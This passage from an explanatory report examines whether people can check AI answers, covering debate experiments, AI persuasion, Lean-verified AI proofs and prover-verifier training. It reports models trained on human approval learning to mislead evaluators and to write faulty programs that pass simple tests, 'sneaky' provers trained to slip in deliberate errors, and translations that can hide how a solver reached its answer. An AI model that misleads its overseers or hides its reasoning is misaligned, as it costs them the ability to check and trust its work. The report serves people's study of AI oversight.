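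Carro and colleagues used stronger debaters (two copies of Claude Opus 4.5) to debate ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each of the 507 participants judged only one case, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not rise after judges heard a single adviser. Even after a debate, judges who chose between two answers were wrong about 42% of the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

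Earlier experiments, from 2022 to 2024, also gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues summarise them as showing that debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently help otherwise. Debate may also help less as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025 and found that debate worked best for a given gap in skill, but that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

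### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed directly how training on approval can affect a judge. The experiment took language models that were small even for 2024 and trained them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve of. The models either answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

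After training, evaluators approved the models' work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the work was hardly more correct. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Although nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, they had learnt to pick out or invent supporting evidence. Their programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

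Today's systems are much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In one study, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, had weeks of notice and could win cash prizes. They moved people's views on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. In another study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity.

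A result about why the AI systems won is more worrying for an overseer: the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learnt a lot.

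These were mostly conversations about political opinions, with nobody arguing the other side, so they don't measure how often a judge in a debate would be wrong. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, a 12.9-point shift had shrunk to 1.9 points. That doesn't help an overseer who has to approve something the same day, but an overseer can limit the length and speed of an AI system's messages. When the researchers limited the AI systems to messages of about 55 words, sent at the speed of a human typist, the systems did no better than debaters who had been coached with the help of AI.

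### Reasons that the system did not use

A cryptographic verifier does not need to know how the prover found its witness, but readers of an explanation usually assume that it describes how the system reached its conclusion. If the letter says that the employee is fit because she has had no blackouts, the employer will expect a blackout to change the system's answer. If the system relied on her age instead, its conclusion may still be right, but the employer now has a false idea of how the system will assess the next employee.

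This is the problem of faithfulness, which is hard to measure even for researchers who can interfere with a model's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did. A simpler test is to ask a model the same question with and without a misleading hint. If the hint changes the answer but the model's chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the written reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. The test can expose an omission, but passing it doesn't show that the reasoning is complete.

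Even an honest person can give an unfaithful account of their reasoning. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater may have reached a belief through experience and intuition, and may have to construct a quite different argument that a layperson can follow. An expert's faithful account of recognising a disease might be "it looked like the others I have seen", which gives a judge nothing to check.

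Some developers show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so readers must trust that the original reasoning was faithful and that the summary didn't leave out a doubtful step. The reasoning itself may also be getting less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning.

### A judge who can ask questions

Someone who defends explanations might accept all of this but reply that the employer doesn't have to take the letter on trust. Unlike a bare verdict, even an imperfect explanation suggests questions she can ask, such as when the last blackout was and whether the new medication causes dizziness.

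The experiments support part of this reply. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges who could question a single adviser still did no better than before. About half of the judges who began with the right answer changed their minds when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Being able to ask questions was not enough, at least when the same system gave the explanation and answered the questions. Judges did better when an opponent was also present. Recchia and colleagues also found that reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, though it gave no advantage overall.

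Looking for evidence elsewhere doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors either. In another of their studies, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators could run the programs on their own test cases. In a pilot study, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the trained models learnt to write faulty programs that passed such tests.

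Questions are most useful when the judge can compare the answer with something the AI system did not write and could not anticipate. If the letter gives the date of the last blackout, an occupational physician can check it against the records, but the employer, who has no right to see them, can only ask the system again.

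## What has happened where AI answers are certified but hardly anyone understands them?

Unlike the employer in the last section, mathematicians have a program, Lean, that can check every step of an AI system's argument without querying the system. During 2026, Lean certified AI-written proofs that only a few people could explain, and in November it certified one that apparently nobody could yet explain in full.

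### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Leonardo de Moura created it at Microsoft in 2013. Most of Lean translates what people or AI systems write into a very small formal language. A short program called the kernel then checks the translated proof one step at a time.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can start by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n. Their sum is then 2(m + n). The kernel confirms that the laws of arithmetic allow each step and that 2(m + n) fits the definition of "even". It checks a proof of several million lines in the same way. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing its business.

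The article also reports four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published on 12 November 2026 for any proof that someone has "checked in Lean":

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Programs can answer the second and third questions and help with the fourth, but people have to answer the first. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because no natural number is negative. If someone declares a and b as natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never below 0, even if that person was thinking of bank balances. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) points out that no machine certifies whether a statement matches what its author meant.

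The third and fourth questions matter because a prover might cheat. On the Lean community's chat forum, Lean Zulip (2025), one user recalled that others immediately thought of many ways to cheat a proposed blockchain system for verified proofs. Lean has also had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof of the theorem, which passed in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers have fixed the bug.

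### Points one unit apart

The first big result of the year turned out well for human readers. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, among n points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart cannot grow much faster than n. For any exponent above 1, even 1.001, the number of pairs should stay below a constant times n raised to that exponent.

OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. By the end of the month, nine mathematicians had published their own version of the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which they describe as digested by humans and somewhat simpler and more general than the AI system's. One of the nine, Will Sawin, also showed that the count can reach a constant times n^1.014114. In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*,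 Senger (2026) reports Sawin's figure and describes his own unfinished attempt to lower the best known upper limit, n^(4/3). He had got stuck on it years earlier and released it because of the new interest in the problem.

Here OpenAI disclosed the argument, and experts certified it by reading it and understood it well enough to simplify and extend it. Formal checking came afterwards. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a Lean version of 14,831 lines, which assumes two earlier theorems whose wording was compared by hand with the original sources. According to Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, someone submitted another Lean proof of the same result in July. It has 1.2 million lines, about 80 times as many, so the length of a Lean proof is a poor guide to how hard its ideas are to explain.

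A counterexample can also be easy to check and still leave people puzzled. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a system of polynomials can be inverted. Several independent mathematicians verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The counterexample showed that the conjecture is false but not why it fails, and Collas says that the conversation then turned to what the counterexample reveals about the conjecture.

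### Two proofs of one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company published a paper and a version of the proof in Lean.

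Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted progress he and Alpöge had made on related equations hours earlier. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

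That dispute is about credit. As for the proof, de Moura told Superinteressante in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that members of the Lean community had run its hundreds of thousands of lines of code through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. The magazine adds that mathematicians were still discussing whether the theorem answers the original question, which no checker can settle.

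The paper and the Lean code contain different arguments in places, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. Both include a step that limits how rough the solution of an equation can be, given how smooth the input is. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses m + 5 and so proves a weaker result. In another step, on the fluid's pressure, both the bound and the method of proving it differ.

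A small example in the study shows how this can happen. The researchers gave ChatGPT a faulty "proof" that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it is under some pressure to replace a faulty argument and none to preserve it.

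Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does prove the theorem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Mismatches in intermediate steps can also be harmless, because a weaker step is enough if it still supports the steps that depend on it. But because of the mismatches, somebody who spends months on the paper will learn an argument that Lean has not checked, and will have to read the code to find the one it has. The paper relates to the code much as an unfaithful chain of thought relates to a model's computation.

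Translating the Lean code back into English would not by itself fix this, because someone would have to check that translation too. The study also argues that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so people can still compare a particular paper with its code, though the researchers found even two such comparisons very time-consuming.

### A sign error and a locked drawer

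OpenAI released 722 more AI-written manuscripts on 6 October, the day that study appeared, and withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error had invalidated. The Indian Express reported in mid-October that 300 of the remaining 719 main results, about 42%, had Lean proofs. Somebody has to read the manuscripts to check the other 419.

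Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told the newspaper that it was wrong to leave researchers with the unpaid work of checking a flood of proofs that may not have been written for people. Lean can do part of that work, and it would have rejected the faulty argument if someone had translated it exactly. But an AI system asked for a Lean version might have fixed the error in the code but left it in the manuscript, as ChatGPT did with the cubic.

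On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. It published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics and is the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory "exists", meaning that it has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page proof and left a committee of five physicists to decide what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. In early November the proof was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check it or learn from it.

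A company that wants to establish a result without showing the proof could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did for its quantum circuit. It would write the argument in Lean and then prove that it holds a file Lean's kernel accepts, using a system like zkPi but extended to all of Lean's logic. For Yang–Mills, someone would also have to state formally what it means for the theory to exist. The newspaper's account of the Yang–Mills proof doesn't mention a zero-knowledge proof, and none of the laboratories seems to have used one for the year's other results. If the committee approves the Yang–Mills proof before publication, outsiders will have something closer to the physician's signed verdict, which they can rely on if they trust the signers.

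The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a statement of principles by mathematicians, allows arguments to be extremely long or difficult, but says that nobody should in principle need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand them. A withheld proof does not meet that standard, though the next major result met it exactly.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, every number at which the function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the primes are spread out as evenly as they could be.

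Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page statement and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof in ordinary mathematical language. He had a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. At ten minutes a page, one person would need over 20 years of full-time work to read it.

A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof, with the endorsement of Lean FRO. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. The statement goes through Buzzard's questions:

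- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adapted it to suit this proof.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement, and both found that they matched.
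- Lean's own kernel and several checkers in other programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The checks used an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

Checking a proof with separately written versions of the kernel protects against shared blind spots much better than using a panel of similar language models. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another. According to Xataka, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who ran many of the checks, put the chance that something was wrong at about zero.

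Official recognition will take longer because the Clay Institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Alpöge can explain the plan of the proof. It builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. One of Stepanov's steps depends on a kind of calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain should be. According to the announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the length is the square root of the range of numbers under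 study, so a range of a million would need a chain of about 1,000 transformations.

He is less sure of the parts that Claude worked out. He writes that he is not yet an expert in them and that his account, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He trusts the Lean code to settle any doubt. So for some of the proof, its named human author is in the same position as everyone else who has run the checker.

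In August Anthropic had handled a smaller result on the same function differently. A research version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the function's zeros obey the hypothesis, up from the previous lower bound of 41.6%. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a concise note for experts, and that Claude also produced a formal proof, so readers got both an explanation and a certificate.

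The Riemann proof belongs with the formal proof of several million lines in the earlier table of knowledge and understanding. Everyone has the whole witness, while almost nobody has the Yang–Mills proof, but in the first days after publication mathematicians could explain the Riemann proof hardly better than the Yang–Mills one. Publication did let people start work on the Riemann proof, which nobody outside OpenAI's circle could do with the Yang–Mills proof. By 22 November Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had released a draft guide to the Riemann proof's methods, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a great deal.

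### What mathematicians want from a proof

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, interviewers had been asking mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Lean had verified but no human could understand. A Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, gives their answers.

De Moura said such a proof would be a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first, as long as several kernels agreed that it was correct. Researchers could then divide it up and study one piece at a time. One precedent is a theorem by the mathematician Peter Scholze, who had lingering doubts about it. According to Lean FRO (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze called Lean an assistant in navigating the "thick jungle" of his proof. But the team started from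 an argument that people had devised and written down.

Ken Ono, of the University of Virginia and the company Axiom, stressed how much would follow just from being certain that the Riemann Hypothesis is true. Hundreds or thousands of papers assume it, and a proof would turn their conditional results into theorems even if the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know how the proof worked. Ono would still want a beautiful proof, and thinks looking for one afterwards would be just as worthwhile.

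Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a 20-billion-token Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that nobody could read would not count as a proof for him. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said that he does mathematics because he wants to understand, and that he would respond to an enormous AI-written proof by asking how it was done. He values rigorous proof because intuition can be wrong, but regards it as a check on understanding, not as understanding itself. He sits on Lean FRO's strategic advisory board, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), so his view does not reflect hostility to Lean.

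Terence Tao of UCLA pointed to the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it with a computer search through a huge number of cases, and Tao says a conceptually clear proof is still missing. He had argued in Buzzard's online thread *Discussion* (2025) that people who look for a proof also learn from failed attempts and from comparing strategies, and that they pass some of this on to the reader in how they present the result. A machine-made proof can pass every test and still lack this insight. Tao added that records of an AI system's intermediate attempts had sometimes interested him more than its final results, so a laboratory could pass on more insight by publishing those records too.

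Adam Brown of Google DeepMind agreed that proof may come without understanding, but he hopes AI systems will also become better than people at explaining proofs. Language models already explain things to him patiently in areas where he is an expert, and he thinks they could do the same for new mathematics. The Navier–Stokes case shows one difficulty with relying on such explanations. Readers need to know whether an AI-written explanation describes the proof that Lean checked, and they can't use Lean to find out.

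Much of the disagreement depends on why a proof is hard to understand. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto distinguishes a badly explained proof from one so complex that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. Mathematicians would work hard to understand the first kind, with AI help, and might well succeed, as they did with the unit-distance result. The second kind would make them more confident of something they already believed but otherwise change their work little. Nobody yet knows which kind the Riemann proof is.

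### Where there is no kernel

The Riemann proof was nearly ideal for certification because the claim fits on one line, other people had written it beforehand, and anyone could run the checkers. The claim "This employee is fit to work at heights" has none of these advantages.

Software is somewhere in between. De Moura recalls that at Microsoft, proving that a program had no bugs used to cost ten times as much as writing it, so it was worth doing only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI may sharply reduce that cost. Buzzard had a five-year project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and in September Anthropic said that Claude had done it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code. But someone still has to write down what a program should do, which for a hospital's record system would take far more than one line.

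Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, took the Riemann proof as a reason to expect that the same methods will make AI systems very good at anything people can definitely test. Even if he is right, their answers would not become reliable where no such test exists. Lean certifies the attempts that succeed, and the failures go unseen. Collas asks how many attempts lay behind the ten long-open problems that OpenAI said in August it had solved for roughly $2,000 of computing each. In mathematics the failures cost money but mislead nobody, because Lean's kernel rejects them. A physician or an employer who uses the same system for a judgment that no program can check will receive both failures and successes, and may not be able to tell them apart.

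## Can models be trained to give reasoning that people can check?

When no program can check an AI system's answer, people have to read it to judge whether it is correct. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval can make this harder. Other researchers have instead tried training models to write solutions in which a weaker reader can spot the mistakes. The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2024.

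### Right answers that nobody can follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, first measured what happens when a model is not trained to make its reasoning checkable. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, which did not lower the reward because the final answers were still right.

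The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those of a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

### A prover with two roles

Kirchner and his co-authors' remedy builds on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The prover is a large model. The verifier is a much smaller one, trained with about a thousandth of the computing, and it stands in for a person who is less capable than the prover. Before each problem, the researchers tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They have the answer key, and each round of training goes like this:

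1. The prover writes many solutions, some right and some wrong. The researchers train the verifier to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover against it. In the helpful role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They mix the new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled the verifier, into the examples for the next round. Both models then start again from their original state.

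The exact reward compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions, and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and −2. The average is 0.5, so the scores relative to that are 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. The two solutions below the average each earn −1, whether right or wrong. If the top solution is correct, it earns 2.5 for a helpful prover and −2.5 for a sneaky one, and the signs reverse if it is wrong.

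The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving the verifier's score to any solution that suited the role and a fixed penalty to any that did not. This worked worse. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, and the researchers suspect that the verifier could then recognise the sneaky ones without finding their mistakes.

The game has its own versions of completeness and soundness. Completeness requires the helpful prover to be right and the verifier to accept its solutions. Soundness requires the verifier to reject every wrong solution from any prover in the same model family, whereas cryptographic soundness covers every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues proved that both conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. But their proof assumes that the prover can be any function, and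 real training may never reach such an equilibrium.

### What the verifier learnt, and what people could do

To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new sneaky provers solely to fool them. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

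Training worked only when the gap in ability between prover and verifier was moderate. When the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and produced rambling nonsense. When the two were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get harder to fool. The researchers had not tuned every setting, so other settings might have worked in these cases. But if the pattern is real, a method that works for people and today's models could stop working as the gap between them grows.

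In the main human test, 75 paid checkers made 15,983 judgments without a calculator or scratch paper. As the prover's training progressed, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems. It is surprising that legibility to a small model carried over to people, because nobody had trained the prover on human judgments.

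The wrong solutions in that test were mistakes the prover made in its helpful role. People saw the sneaky prover's solutions only in a pilot study, with ten checkers and a one-minute limit, and their accuracy fell from round to round. The researchers warn that the pilot may be flawed, since the checkers saw the rounds in order over a month and could have learnt or grown tired. But one would expect a fall, because the researchers retrained only the verifier, not the people, on each new batch of misleading solutions.

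Two of the sneaky solutions show how the mistakes changed. In a problem from the opening round, a student has three hours for three exams and spends 45 minutes on the first and 90 on the second. The solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. In a problem from round 3, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon and costs $50 a gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25, rounds up to four gallons, and charges each flatmate $100. Only the division is wrong. It should give 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. A checker with 45 seconds and no scratch paper could easily miss the error.

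There is fairly good evidence that this training helps people catch honest mistakes, at least in simple arithmetic, but no good evidence that it helps them catch deliberate ones. The method also produces a model skilled at making deliberate mistakes. Kirchner and his co-authors suggest using that model to train AI critics.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. OpenAI says the method kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness, a tax of 20 percentage points.

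A developer competing on accuracy would not willingly accept that large a loss. But part of the loss may arise because the prover had to work out the answer in the same text that it used to justify it. Mathematicians do the two separately, filling a notebook with false starts before writing a clean proof. Kirchner and his co-authors had similarly suggested having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution, partly because rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks may teach it to hide its intentions.

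Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's working and writes a version for the verifier. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

They proved that the game is in equilibrium, again with the verifier committing first, exactly when three conditions hold:

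- The translator always gives the same final answer as the solver.
- The verifier accepts the translator's solution whenever its answer is correct.
- The verifier rejects every solution with a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

The prover in the 2024 game had to be right every time to satisfy the definition. Here the solver can be wrong. When it is, the translator passes on the wrong answer and the verifier should reject it. This setup is closer to what an overseer needs from a real system.

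Kim and Lee used much smaller models, with a solver and translator of 7 billion weights and a verifier of 1.5 billion. The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right before translation and 56.9% after it, so the tax almost disappeared. Their version of the 2024 method, with a single prover, got only 22.3% right.

That comparison favours the translator, because Kim and Lee's single prover had to write its checkable solution from scratch, whereas the translator could start from a finished solution. They say this may have been another main cause of the gap. They also changed several details of the 2024 method. Most importantly, they ran no tests with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, but they did not measure whether anyone found mistakes in them easier to catch.

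### What the translation leaves out

Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and theirs did 99.8% of the time. This is a much weaker standard than the one used in research on chains of thought, where faithfulness concerns the process that produced the answer.

One sample problem shows the difference. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The solver multiplies 42 by 3 to get 126, adds 42, and answers 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator writes that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer 168, leaving out the addition. After the same training, the sneaky translator writes the same two steps but gives the answer 126.

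The two solutions have practically identical working but different answers. A reader can tell which is right only by doing the missing step. That is easy with 42 and 126, but in a long argument the missing step might be the hard one. This is a single example, and Kim and Lee present it as a proof that gets to the point, but nothing in the reward would have discouraged the omission. The reward depends on whether the answers match and how convincing the text is to the verifier. The translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning and explain every step, but the training doesn't test whether it does.

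A translator could therefore replace the solver's argument with a different one that leads to the same answer, as ChatGPT did when it turned a faulty proof about a cubic into a valid Lean proof. This does no harm, and may even help, if all that matters is whether the answer is right. But it matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to know how the solver works, because if the solver guessed or relied on a leaked answer key, the translation would be a tidy derivation with no sign of that. A reader learns nothing about the solver from a text that a translator could have written from the problem and the final answer alone, for the same reason that a verifier learns nothing from a record that a simulator could have produced.

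An overseer can at least keep the solver's original working and compare the two. But the working is only what the solver wrote down, and it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Short proofs about a model

In a different line of research, called mechanistic interpretability, people try to work out from a trained model's internal numbers what procedure it carries out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether a description of that procedure could reduce the computation needed to prove that a model is accurate.

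They trained 151 tiny models to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so one way to prove a model's accuracy is to try them all. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

The researchers then examined the models' internal numbers and found that a model gives larger input numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size. The model then copies the number with the most weight. A proof that uses this fact can skip most of the inputs. For example, to cover the input 5, 12, 40, 9, the proof only has to check simpler inputs that contain only 40, 9 and at most one of the other two numbers.

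| Proof | Knowledge of the model that it uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy that it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | None | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | How the model's parts fit together, and that the order of the numbers barely matters | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking even those one by one | The full account of weighting and copying | About 2 million | 70.2% |

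Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building a proof, averaging their figures over 151 models. Shorter proofs generally drew on more understanding of the model, and the researchers could sometimes read facts about the model off a short proof. But shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, and how much weaker depended partly on how accurate the account of the model was. Among proofs of similar length that relied on the same simplification, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that the simplification fitted better.

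Unlike an ordinary explanation, these proofs give a valid lower limit on accuracy for any model of this kind, because they assume that any part the researchers can't explain does as much damage as it could. A mistaken account of the model weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false, so nobody can use a persuasive but wrong explanation to get a bad model past the check.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies this method to a disagreement about how certain small networks work. The networks had learnt to combine elements of a group, for example to work out the effect of reordering five objects twice. The paper turns both its own explanation and earlier ones into proofs, and its explanation gives stronger guarantees with shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method more generally for grading explanations of a model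 on both accuracy and simplicity.

The obstacle is the size of large models. When Gross and his co-authors simplified several parts of a model separately, each simplification introduced only a small error. But in the proof they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way, so the guarantee was worthless, even though the real combined error was tiny. Large models have far more parts, and so more errors to allow for. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

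A proof that is short for a computer can still involve two million arithmetic operations, which nobody would read. People instead read the general argument for why the calculation gives a valid limit, and the researchers say that their proofs led to no essentially new insights about the models. Demanding a short proof gives researchers a reason to look for understanding and a way to measure it, but they still have to find it themselves. The guarantee also concerns overall accuracy across all inputs, so an employer could not use it to determine whether the answer about one employee was wrong.

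### Measuring whether a weaker reader can follow

For full-sized models, researchers have to work with the written reasoning, and they have begun to measure how legible it is. Emmons and colleagues had a language model score chains of thought on their scales for readability and coverage. To test the scoring, they deliberately damaged good reasoning by encoding the text or deleting steps, and the scores fell as they should. Five models from 2025 averaged between 97% and 100% of the maximum for readability and between 95% and 99% for coverage.

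Those scores cover only questions that the models answered correctly. This restriction was reasonable, since a confused model writes confused reasoning and the researchers wanted to measure transparency, not ability. But it means a high score doesn't show that a reader would notice a mistake. The researchers also say the scores are no substitute for testing models that are trying to evade a monitor.

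Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, instead tested whether a weaker model could use the reasoning. They cut off a chain of thought partway, gave the first part to a small model, and recorded whether it could finish the problem. They repeated this at many points along each chain and averaged the results. A chain scores well if it helps the small model early, and badly if it skips steps that only a strong model could fill in. The study covers 84,396 chains from 12 openly available models.

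The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12. Emmons and colleagues had given it 99.7% for readability and 96.7% for coverage. The two results are compatible, because one is a ranking and the other an absolute score, and because a weak reader may be unable to follow a text that a capable reader finds complete. More accurate models tended to help the small model slightly less (a correlation of −0.39), but there were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the four most accurate models and came first. Longer chains of reasoning helped more, so developers who shorten a model's reasoning to save money may be making it harder to check.

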